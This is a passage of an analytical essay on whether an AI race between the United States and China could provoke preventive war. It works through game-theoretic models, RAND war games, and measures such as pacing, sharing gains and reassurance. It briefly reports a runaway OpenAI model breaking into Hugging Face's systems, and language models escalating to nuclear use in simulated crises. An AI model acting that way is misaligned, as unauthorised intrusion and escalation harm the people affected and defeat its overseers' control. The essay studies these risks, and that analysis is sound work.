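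Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, the investment is 10, each state loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the winner takes everything. The suicide region then covers AGI values from 20 to 120. If AGI is worth 60, the leader's expected payoff is −30 and the follower's is −50, so each state wants to lead. If each state lost 1,000 in a catastrophe instead, the region would extend from 20 to 1,020. The greater danger would not delay deployment, but it would make early deployment far more harmful.

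The result depends on what happens to a state that waits. In Tan's model, its rival deploys, so waiting does not protect the state from the catastrophe. If both could wait, each would get 0, which is much better than −30. Tan makes a similar point about nuclear deterrence, where a state that holds its fire survives. If waiting were worth 0, the threshold for action would be 120 with the numbers above, and it would rise with the cost of the catastrophe.

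Tan and the August essay disagree mainly about whether a state can count on its rival to wait. Tan says Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while his own model describes a race already under way, where the rival is assumed to accelerate by default. But a race that has begun can still slow down. The cancellation explains why one state would not stop alone, but it does not settle whether two states could stop together.

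The result also depends on both states seeing the same risk whichever of them deploys first. Suppose each thinks its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. The expected harm from a catastrophe is then 20 higher if the rival deploys first. That is more than the investment of 10, so to keep its rival from deploying first, each state would deploy even an AGI with no economic value. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium".

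The bottom of the suicide region also depends on the assumption that the winner takes all. It would rise from 20 to 100 if the follower kept 40% of the benefit. The CNAS study gives a reason to expect the follower to keep some of it, since even a state with AGI would have to find uses for it that were cheaper or better than the alternatives.

In Tan's model, a desperate trailing power that learns its rival is close to deploying AGI may release its own unsafe system early in self-defence instead of attacking. But an attack might look better to it. Suppose we add to the model a strike that is certain to stop the leader, after which the attacker doesn't deploy AGI either. The attacker would avoid the catastrophe and bear only the losses from the war. If AGI is worth 60 and a catastrophe means a loss of 100, striking would be better than deploying first as long as the war losses were below 30.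 If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, that limit rises to 480. The risk of catastrophe could therefore give a state a strong reason to attack even if it doesn't slow the race.

The speed of progress affects whether a state ends up between Tan's thresholds, but not the thresholds themselves, which depend only on payoffs at the moment of deployment. If the value of AGI rises smoothly, it reaches 20 long before it reaches 120, and someone deploys at an expected loss. If it jumps from 15 to 150, the leader can deploy with an expected gain of 15. On this narrow point, an abrupt advance looks safer than a gradual one. That benefit could easily disappear, because Tan assumes that safety research takes time. If the jump left so little time that the chance of safe AGI fell to 30%, the leader would expect to lose 35.

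### Who would attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, offer a framework instead of equations. RAND published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The players are a state and a hostile rival, and the state decides whether to use force to stop the balance of power from moving against it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes their four variables in his newsletter (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*):

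- How the balance of power is likely to shift. Size, speed and permanence all matter, so this covers more than Δ.
- How well different kinds of preventive action would work.
- How much they would cost, including the risk of a wider war.
- Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. This includes the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without fighting.

The last variable brings in the hostility between states that Powell's condition leaves out. Canada does not plan for war whenever American power grows.

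Burdette and Demelash find the risk of attack highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. Clark argues that slow adoption of AI lowers the risk, because governments that are behind feel they have time to catch up. Both accounts support the distinction between gradual and abrupt advantage. But leaders act on what they expect, so a gradual shift that a government mistakes for an abrupt one could still lead to war.

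Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios for preventive military action and judge that the absolute probability of war is low. They also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This nearly reverses the usual picture, in which the trailing power attacks before it is too late.

The inequality for a limited strike helps to explain how both findings could be right. A trailing power might see a 30% chance of being dominated and consider that 80% as bad as general war. A strike might have a 40% chance of preventing domination and a 12% chance of starting a general war. If general war counts as a loss of 1, the strike would avoid an expected loss of 0.096 (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4) and add one of 0.12, so the trailing power holds back.

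Now suppose the leader has AGI and is 90% sure that its rival will soon have it too. Losing the monopoly would be only a fifth as bad as general war. With the leader's AI, a strike has a 70% chance of success, and the risk of general war falls to 3%. If general war counts as a loss of 1, the strike avoids an expected loss of 0.126 and adds only 0.03. The leader has a stronger reason to attack than the trailing power, even though it has much less to lose.

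The finding depends on whether the rival could still retaliate. With these invented numbers, if it could, and a strike carried a 15% risk of general war, the leader would hold back too. The historical record is mixed. Israel bombed nuclear programmes in weaker states, but the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons.

A trailing power would also have to believe several doubtful things before it attacked. Patell and Guest list three: that AI can bring a decisive advantage at all, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use that advantage to threaten its rivals' survival. A Chinese leader who gave each claim an even chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, would put the chance of all three at one in eight. On that estimate, Burdette and Demelash are right to expect restraint most of the time.

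But a rival might still attack. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at the low end of published views on the risk of preventive war, and Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. In the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller argues that fear of a disarming strike could lead to preventive action even if such a strike were technically impossible. Miles Brundage warns in the same volume that a state in this position might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first". Even Burdette and Demelash accept that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they expect AGI to leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction and think they can prevent this without a general war.

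The more likely a leader seems to attack to keep its monopoly, the more reason the trailing power has to attack first. If Beijing believes that Washington would bomb Chinese laboratories to protect a monopoly, accepting the American lead no longer looks peaceful. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that such an attack would eventually cause a general war, and a 25% chance that its own strike would cause one now. If its strike would remove the later danger, striking raises the risk of general war by only five percentage points. A low estimate of the chance that a desperate trailing power will attack is therefore reliable only if the leader also seems unlikely to strike.

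### Gradual and abrupt advantage compared

| Model | Can a state attack? | Gradual advantage | Abrupt advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | In the argument, but not in the trust dilemma | Rivals keep pace, or intervene before the lead becomes decisive | The rival has reason to attack, unless it is unaware, deceived or hopeful of winning |
| Root | Yes, by sabotage or a strike | Silent on gradual progress; mutual sabotage occurs even without wonder weapons | Wonder weapons make the situation less stable |
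| Abraham and colleagues | No | Silent on attack | Countries accelerate if the gain from being first outweighs the risk; silent on attack |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Only in its nuclear comparison | Silent | The first superintelligence wins; both sides can agree to pause if the danger is great enough; silent on attack |
| Tan | No; "preemption" means deploying first | Same thresholds as for an abrupt advantage; silent on attack | Same thresholds as for a gradual advantage; silent on attack |
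| Burdette and Demelash | Yes | Lower risk, because states that are behind expect to catch up | Highest risk, especially if leaders expect a lasting lead; war still unlikely overall |

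## What if neither side knows how close the other is?

Powell's condition for war assumes that both states can foresee how far power will shift. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most preventive wars would never happen if states could foresee this. Large, fast shifts in power usually begin with a state's decision to build new weapons. If a rival could see that decision and would go to war to stop the weapons, the threat of war would deter the state from building them, and the war would be unnecessary. Preventive war becomes possible when the rival can't tell whether the state is building them.

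### Attacking without evidence

In Debs and Monteiro's model, a target state can secretly invest in a military programme that would make it much stronger. The other state, the deterrer, may or may not detect the investment before choosing between a peaceful bargain and an attack that stops the programme.

A simplified version, with invented numbers and no bargaining, shows how this can lead to war. The target gives up 2 to pursue the programme, gains 10 if it completes it, and loses 10 if it is attacked. The deterrer loses 4 if it attacks, whether or not there is a programme to destroy, and 10 if the target completes one. The deterrer can miss an existing programme but never has a false alarm.

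If the deterrer is sure to detect a programme, the target won't start one, because it would lose 2 on the programme and another 10 in the attack. Any chance of detection above 40% is enough to deter it. If the chance is only 20% and the deterrer attacks only when it has evidence, the target can expect to gain 4 by starting a programme (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 2). The deterrer knows this, so finding no evidence doesn't reassure it. But if the deterrer always attacked, with or without evidence, the target would never start a programme, and the attacks would be pointless.

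In equilibrium, both sides are unpredictable. The target starts a programme about 45% of the time, and the deterrer, when it has seen nothing, attacks two-thirds of the time. In 60% of these attacks there is no programme. If the deterrer's loss from attacking were 2 instead of 4, that figure would rise to 80%. A smaller loss deters more targets from arming, but the deterrer also needs less suspicion before it attacks. Debs and Monteiro also find, oddly, that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to be waged against a state that isn't arming.

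They use the model to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American leaders saw an Iraqi nuclear weapon as a much greater danger than before, and they expected to overthrow Saddam Hussein at little cost. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no active nuclear programme, but they could not prove that none existed. Iraq had abandoned its programme years earlier. On this reading, Washington had enough reason to invade as long as it could not rule out that Iraq was arming.

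The model fits the case less well if the uncertainty was partly feigned. American officials publicly claimed to know more than they did, and some may have wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found. Krainin objects more generally that a shift built up over many years of economic growth can cause a preventive war even when everyone can see the shift coming.

In Iraq the stronger state had to guess about the weaker one, but in AI the trailing power has to guess about a leader that may be stronger and has nuclear weapons. The trailing power won't attack, even with perfect evidence, if an attack would harm it more than the leader's success would, and the leader can then race openly. The model therefore applies to AI mainly if the trailing power thinks it could strike the leader's programme and keep the conflict limited.

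A leader would also find it harder to prove its innocence. A country can show that it isn't enriching uranium by opening its plants to inspectors. But an AI leader with no wish to dominate anyone would still have the data centres, chips and researchers, and a company can use the same computers to answer customers' questions one week and train a much more powerful model the next.

### Strike now or wait for proof?

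Suppose a trailing power suspects that the leader is on course for domination. It can strike now, or wait and strike only if the danger proves real. The following illustration counts a general war as a loss of 1 and domination as an equal loss. It uses the same values as the earlier inequality for a limited strike: a 30% chance that the leader will dominate if nobody stops it (q), a 60% chance that a strike would prevent this (s), and a 10% chance that a strike would start a general war (e).

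- Striking now has an expected loss of 0.22. Of this, 0.12 comes from strikes that fail to prevent domination (0.3 × 0.4) and 0.10 from general war.
- Waiting has an expected loss of 0.15 if there is always time to act after the proof arrives. The trailing power then strikes only in the 30% of cases where the danger is real, and each of those strikes has an expected loss of 0.5.
- If there is never time to act, waiting has an expected loss of 0.30, because the leader dominates in all of those cases.

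If t is the chance of having time, waiting has an expected loss of 0.30 − 0.15t. This is less than the expected loss from striking, 0.22, only if t is above about 0.53. So a government should wait if it thinks t is above that threshold and strike if it thinks t is below it.

The table shows how this changes with the government's suspicion of the leader.

| Chance that the leader will dominate (q) | Loss from striking now | Loss from waiting, always time | Loss from waiting, never time | Wait if the chance of having time is above |
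|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The clearest difference between a gradual and an abrupt advantage is whether the trailing power has time to wait for better evidence. If the leader gains two points a year, the trailing power can wait and still have almost every option it had before. The chance that it will have time to respond is close to 1, so even a very suspicious government does better to wait. If the leader's advantage arrives in one jump, the first solid proof may be the weapon that makes a response impossible. Even a government that thinks the leader is probably harmless may then do better to strike.

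The illustration is biased toward waiting because it assumes a later strike would be just as likely to succeed. If the chance of success fell from 60% to 40% by the time the proof arrived, the trailing power should wait only if it was at least 89% sure it would still have time to strike.

Governments would therefore care a lot about how long a rival's project will take. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites a model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state receives unreliable reports about a rival's efforts to arm. The estimated time to completion predicted preventive war better than the fact that the rival was arming. For AI, this estimate is perhaps the hardest thing to get right, since even people inside the leading companies disagree about it by years.

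### False alarms

Real evidence would also be less reliable than proof. Suppose a trailing power's intelligence service catches 80% of real bids for dominance in time to act, but also raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no bid. If the government thought there was a 5% chance of a bid before an alarm, the alarm should raise its estimate to only about 30%. With the same values for s and e, attacking is better than doing nothing whenever that estimate is above one in six. The government would therefore be right to attack by its own reckoning, even though in about seven in ten such attacks the rival would not have been making a bid.

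*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* treats intelligence about a rival's AI progress as too unreliable to justify a war. Unreliable intelligence is a good reason not to start one, but it doesn't show that governments will hold back. In Debs and Monteiro's model, poor intelligence makes the attack possible.

False alarms are also a reason to doubt that slow progress is always safer. If the chance of a false alarm is 10% each year, the chance of at least one is 19% over two years and 65% over ten. Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House volume that the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments are likely to miscalculate. She thinks faster development could make relations between the powers more stable by ending that period sooner.

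Faster progress would shorten the period of ambiguity and so bring fewer false alarms, but it would also leave less time to check each alarm before acting on it. In the illustration, if the chance of having time to check fell from 0.9 to 0.4, waiting would become the worse choice instead of the better one. Kreps's argument is strongest if AGI turns out not to be decisive, because clarity would then calm everyone. If AGI is decisive, clarity would come too late for the trailing power.

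### What could a rival see?

A rival could estimate the leader's computing power from satellite photographs and customs records, but those sources would not show whether the leader had a better algorithm.

Direct access to a company's internal data would be of limited help. Even with Anthropic's data, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would have to steal that data and would then have the same difficulty interpreting it. It might learn more by watching what people did. If the leader suddenly stopped selling its best models, or its officials started moving researchers to guarded sites, something would probably have changed.

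A halt in publishing can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a Soviet bomb. A rival today could watch for AI researchers who stop publishing, but this is a much weaker clue than it was in 1942 because AI companies already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons.

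Delaney thinks a large algorithmic breakthrough could catch China off guard, but that this would be surprising because AI progress has so far been fairly steady. This argument is reasonable for models that companies sell but less reassuring for models they keep to themselves, because a rival that sees only the released models can miss a widening internal lead.

A breakthrough that nobody outside the company knows about can't provoke an attack. The danger comes when only part of the news leaks. A spy might report that a laboratory had made a discovery but not how important it was. The rival would then have to decide whether the shift in power was about to happen or had already happened, in which case attacking would be useless. A rival could even hear of the breakthrough before Washington did, and then mistake Washington's honest denials for lies.

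Accidents can also look like attacks. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* describes how a runaway OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face discovered the break-in but didn't know who was responsible until OpenAI told it. Stella Biderman, head of the non-profit EleutherAI, remarked that people would have called it cyberwarfare if the model had been Chinese. The two companies were on the same side, but a government that found a foreign AI inside its military networks would have less reason to believe an apology.

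### Would openness make the race safer?

In Debs and Monteiro's model, openness prevents war. A state won't make a bid for power if it expects its rival to notice, and a state that isn't making one can show its rival that it isn't. Inspections and verification agreements could provide some of this openness. But a race can also end in disaster without an attack, and it is less clear how openness affects that risk.

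Emery-Xu and colleagues study a race between two states to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as an advanced AI system. Each state starts with some capability and decides how much of it to devote to safety, which lowers its chance of winning. The winner deploys the technology, and if it has devoted too little to safety, a disaster may harm both states equally. The model compares three situations in which neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or each knows both.

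Ignorance of a rival's progress can drive an unnecessary race. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, which the United States pursued partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein, who had written to President Roosevelt about the bomb, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Knowing the rival's progress can make the race safer or more dangerous. Two states compete less when they discover they are far apart, because the leader can be careful and still stay ahead, and the follower has little hope of winning. But if they learn they are level, they may cut safety drastically, because a little extra speed could decide the race.

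Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. The table below shows the model's results for invented numbers. In this example, complete safety lowers a state's performance by one unit, and losing the race is as bad for the state as a disaster. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 units wins about 65% of the time in the less decisive race and about 88% of the time in the highly decisive one.

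| | Chance of disaster if both know they are level | Chance of disaster if both know one is 1.1 units ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Less decisive race | 33% | about 11% |
| Highly decisive race | 80% | about 10% |

A state that is 1.1 units ahead can be almost completely safe and still probably win, so the risk is low in both races. Learning that the race is level does far more harm when small leads are decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race is less risky when knowledge of both states' capabilities is public than when it is private, unless the race is highly decisive.

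It isn't obvious which kind of race AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology improves on an existing one, because the states know what it takes to make progress. If more chips and larger training runs reliably produce better AI, then AI is this kind of race, and publishing an accurate comparison of two close rivals could be dangerous. If winning depends on discovering an unexpected algorithm, luck matters more and openness should help.

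Neither state can attack in the model, although Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a coming shift in power can provoke an attack. Allowing attacks could reverse one of their conclusions. A trailing power that learns it is hopelessly behind has less reason to rush out an unsafe system, but it has the most reason to attack. Openness is therefore most useful early on, while the leader can still decide not to seek dominance, because later it may only confirm the trailing power's fears.

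### What players did in war games

Governments have never faced this choice over AI, so researchers have asked people to act it out. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants advised the American president during an invented crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario. Participants first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company asked for government support and claimed it had already built AGI.

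Participants had to judge whether each claim was true, including their own side's. They wanted the government to be able to determine quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Participants who expected a lasting advantage called for a more aggressive response, even though this meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Two advisers given the same intelligence could disagree about whether to act because they defined AGI differently.

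Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, but the exercise did not push everyone towards confrontation. Those who worried most about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

People were more willing to escalate in another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, which *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes. In six sessions in 2025, RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior national security officials played the cabinet-level committee that advises the president in an emergency. In the scenario, China had built an AI system that could find and repair flaws in software, and American spies were rapidly losing access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and the evidence pointed to China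 but didn't prove it was responsible.

Many participants wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it disappeared, and several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it". They argued this even though they knew little about what the Chinese system could do or how American models compared with it. This matches the illustration's prediction of how people will behave when they expect to run out of time before they can be sure. However, the participants faced no consequences for their advice, and they were considering sabotage and espionage, which are far less drastic than general war.

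Attribution was also a problem in a related exercise. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the Robot Insurgency scenario covers four runs in which rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack. Identifying who or what was behind the attack was one of the main things participants needed to do before they could recommend a response to other countries.

Participants in these exercises play American officials, so the exercises reveal little about how Beijing would reason. RAND has also developed Breakwater, a game specifically about preventive attack. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the game explores when competitors in an AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down. It also tests how players' beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they will take, which makes it a way to compare gradual and abrupt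 advantage. RAND offers only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so Breakwater can suggest what might make players attack, but not how likely a real government is to do so.

Real Chinese and American participants can misread each other even without AI. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a private crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A leader that quietly moved its AI laboratories to safer sites to avoid tempting an attacker might be misread in the same way.

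### Deadlines in games between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 nuclear crisis games between the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, each acting as the leader of a nuclear-armed state. Twelve games had a time limit and nine had no explicit deadline. Both sides chose their moves simultaneously from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

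GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 was all-out nuclear war, the median of its highest moves rose from 175, a nuclear show of force, to 900, above the threshold for threatening a strategic nuclear strike. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the game's random accidents raised a slightly less extreme choice to that level. Claude's median, by contrast, was about 850 with or without a deadline.

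Some of the models' reasoning resembled the logic of preventive war. In a game about a rising rival, Claude described itself as "the declining hegemon" and argued that accepting the other side's gains would lead to losses around the world. It had publicly signalled a show of force but then threatened a strategic nuclear strike.

Unlike leaders, language models have no cities to lose and no voters or generals to answer to. They also learned about crises partly from books in which the crises end badly. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios instead of testing the same scenario with and without one, so something else in those scenarios may have caused part of the effect. The results are at most a hint that a closing window can make a cautious player reckless.

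In a war game between AI players that War on the Rocks described in September 2026, two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute instead avoided war in the first round, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. The organisers then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two states avoided war again, this time without any demonstrations. The new weapons shifted the balance only slightly, so the game is a better test of a gradual advantage than of an abrupt one.

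## How could the leading power remove the reason to attack?

If the trailing power would attack only to stop the leading power from growing much stronger, the leading power could prevent the attack by agreeing to grow less. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) points out that most models of preventive war leave out this option. They let two states divide a territory, but not the weapons and resources that decide who would win a war over it.

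In Chadefaux's model, two states bargain over territory and military resources in two rounds. In each round, one state proposes how to divide both, and the other accepts or fights. The military resources each state holds after the first round determine its chance of winning a fight in the second. Chadefaux proves that the two states never fight in this model, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. The leader doesn't have to promise restraint, because once it has given up military resources it is too weak to demand more.

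Powell's earlier example suggests how much the leader might have to give up in such a deal. The leader's chance of winning was about to rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and the trailing power attacked because fighting was worth 8 to it and waiting only 6.32. Suppose the leader scraps enough weapons to hold its chance at 0.75. It concedes the whole stake in the first year and takes 0.6 a year afterwards, which leaves the trailing power 0.4 a year. Waiting is then worth 8.6 to the trailing power, so it doesn't attack. The leader gets 11.4, compared with 8 from a war. If the leader will set the terms after the shift, it has to hold its chance to about 0.54, which means giving up nine-tenths of its expected gain in power, but it still does better than it would in a war.

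States have made such deals. After the First World War the United States was building a fleet that would soon have overtaken Britain's, but under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 it accepted limits and destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the 18th century the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Chadefaux suspects that many more cases have left no trace, because a state that expects trouble can quietly decide not to grow. But such deals don't always last. Japan abandoned the naval limits in 1936 and attacked the United States five years later.

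Chadefaux's proof also leaves out rebuilding. His game ends after the second round, so the leader cannot later replace what it gave up.

### Why the bargain is harder for AI

A state can scrap battleships one at a time, but some kinds of power can't be given up in parts. Chadefaux's example is a state's first nuclear weapon. The leader then has to concede either so much that it becomes the vulnerable side or so little that its rival still attacks. Knowledge is also hard to give up. An AI leader could move chips abroad, but it couldn't make its researchers forget an algorithm. Chadefaux thinks this is less of a problem than it seems, because knowledge helps win wars mainly when combined with material resources, and states can bargain over those. This argument applies to AI only as long as computing power limits what a good algorithm can do.

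Chips and models also make a country richer, so limiting them costs it growth as well as power. Chadefaux finds that bargaining can fail in this situation if the two states value the future differently. The leader has to make concessions now and collect its reward later, and an impatient leader won't. Chadefaux expects autocracies to be more patient than democracies, so the most dangerous pair would be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy. China and the United States would fit that description if China fell behind in AI. But he warns that nobody can directly observe how patient a state is.

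Other countries and domestic politics can also make concessions difficult. An American concession large enough to satisfy China might leave the United States weaker against Russia. In 1930 someone tried to assassinate the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, who had signed another naval agreement that many on the right regarded as treason.

If the two sides can't reach a full bargain, the leader can still weaken its rival's reason to attack. Under the earlier inequality, a limited strike is worthwhile for the rival if s·q·L exceeds e·W. A slower shift can lower q, the chance that the leader will dominate. Reassurance can lower L, the loss the rival expects from domination, or the chance that the leader would use its power to dominate. Resilience lowers s, the chance that a strike would work.

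With q at 0.3, s at 0.6 and L equal to general war, a strike avoided an expected loss of 0.18 and added one of 0.1. A single measure would have to cut q, s or L by about 45% to make the strike a bad choice. Cutting all three by a fifth would also be enough, because the avoided loss would fall to 0.092, below the added loss of 0.1. Several weak measures may therefore succeed together, provided the trailing power believes in them.

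### Slowing the shift

The best-known proposal for slowing AI isn't mainly about war. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was worried by how much AI had begun to speed up its own development, and by the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

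1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees. Anthropic has committed itself to this step whatever its competitors do.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

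The plan conflicts with another of Amodei's aims. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, those projects could pull ahead and enable China to dominate the democracies militarily. Amodei therefore wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. Beijing could see this as a plan to win the race more carefully.

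Pacing might still make an attack less likely, because speed matters even when the total shift stays the same. In the earlier case, the leader's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.9, war destroys a fifth of the stake and the yearly δ is 0.95. War is certain if the rise takes two years but not if pacing stretches it to four, although the leader may have to make very large concessions in the meantime. The leader could cancel this benefit by using those years to widen the gap with tighter chip controls.

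The United States might be able to slow down without losing its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. So an American slowdown would slow China too. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer safety testing before release would probably preserve the lead and might widen it, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to copy.

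This makes it easier for the United States to slow down alone, but it is less reassuring to China, especially if American companies keep building at full speed and only delay releases. China would then see less of what those companies had and have more reason to suspect a large hidden lead.

Under pacing, the leader can still speed up again because it keeps its chips and researchers. Evaluators can report a broken commitment but cannot undo it. The trailing power gains time, which is useful only if it can strengthen its own position before the leader speeds up.

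The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal, but the two governments did not. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a Global Times article that called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Washington thus feared that pacing would make America lose its lead, the opposite of what Chinese state media feared. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei has since written a second essay setting out five elements he thinks any effective AI law should include.

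### Sharing the gains

The leader could also offer its rival a share of what AI produces, such as new medicines or extra wealth. In Powell's example, the trailing power expected to keep 0.28 a year after a shift of 0.4. If the leader paid enough to raise this to 0.5, waiting would be worth 10.5 to the trailing power, which would then have no reason to attack. But after the shift, the leader could cut the share back to 0.28, so the offer doesn't solve the commitment problem.

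Chadefaux distinguishes between benefits and power, and the leader could remove the reason to attack by sharing power. The leader can stop a payment, which is only a benefit, but it can't easily take back chips installed in the rival's own data centres, which are a source of power. A copy of the leader's best model would also be hard to take back, but at the current pace it would be out of date within months. A leader that fears what its rival would do with power has an obvious reason not to share it, and sharing it would also put dangerous systems in more hands.

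France and West Germany took a middle course in 1951, when they agreed to place their coal and steel industries under a common authority. Each could keep growing, but neither could prepare for war without giving the other early warning. The authority could impose fines but could not use force to collect them. An equivalent for AI might supervise the largest data centres in the United States and China, though these two countries are not building an alliance, as France and West Germany were.

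### Making the leader's victory less frightening

Patell and Guest propose that the United States keep its lead but show that it would never use it for trampling, their word for threatening another country's survival. They call this restraint, and they think it is in the United States' own interest because a rival's preventive war would badly harm the country even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes chose nuclear forces that made the balance more stable instead of forces better suited to winning a war.

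An aggressive leader would want to look restrained too. Suppose the leader would lose 50 if attacked, and that domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. Sacrificing 10 as a gesture of restraint would not show which kind the leader is, because either kind would give up 10 to avoid losing 50.

A penalty that falls only on a leader that breaks its promise is more useful, but it has to be at least as large as the gain from domination. If the penalty is a loss of reputation worth 20, an aggressive leader will break the promise and still gain 80 overall. If the loss is worth 120, even an aggressive leader will keep it. The rival can then rely on the promise without knowing which kind of leader it faces.

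Patell and Guest consider a wide range of measures. The table shows the main ones and why each might fail once the leader had won.

| Measure | How it could reassure a rival | What might go wrong after victory |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and regular diplomacy | Breaking a promise would damage the country's reputation, and repeated talks can show that its aims haven't changed | A dominant country may not need other countries' goodwill, and its voters may not object |
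| Officials with a record of restraint | Rivals can judge them by their past actions | They may leave office, or change once domination becomes possible |
| Respect for sovereignty in the rules that define how AI models should behave | The models may refuse to help with trampling | The government can change the rules |
| More power for Congress over first strikes and covert action | More people would have a chance to object | Congress might agree to the attack |
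| Valuable assets held by a third party | The leader would lose them if it broke its promise | It might take them back by force, or be too rich to care |

Limits on the leading power's use of force may not cover AI attacks if they are written for conventional war. A 2014 American bill, for example, would have required the president to consult Congress about combat that involved members of the armed forces and was expected to last more than a week. An attack by AI systems could be over in hours and involve no soldiers. Some measures could also backfire. New rules for secret weapons designed by AI, for instance, might convince a rival that such weapons were close.

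Assets held by a third party are the most promising of these measures, because attacking would bring a real loss that doesn't depend on reputation. The United States could place many AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. The host could destroy them if the United States attacked a rival, so an American government that wanted to keep them would have to strike both countries at once. This is close to Chadefaux's idea of giving up power, since the United States would no longer fully control some of its own computers. Patell and Guest accept that this proposal is far outside what governments would consider today.

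They concede that it would be very hard to reassure a rival that was certain the United States would win and meant to trample it. A doubtful rival is much easier to reassure. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 70% chance that AI can bring a decisive advantage, a 70% chance that the United States would then gain it, and a 50% chance that the United States would use the advantage to trample China. The overall chance of being trampled is then 24.5%, which is above the threshold of about 17% for a worthwhile strike in the earlier example. If American restraint cut the 50% figure to 30%, the overall chance would fall to 14.7%, and China would do better to wait.

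### Could AI make a promise binding?

A leader's promises would matter less if it could make trampling its rival impossible. Patell and Guest call such a step a foreclosure guarantee. For example, a developer might build models that lack the skills needed for domination, or that refuse to help with it even when the developer's own government asks. A rival that could confirm this would not have to trust anyone's intentions.

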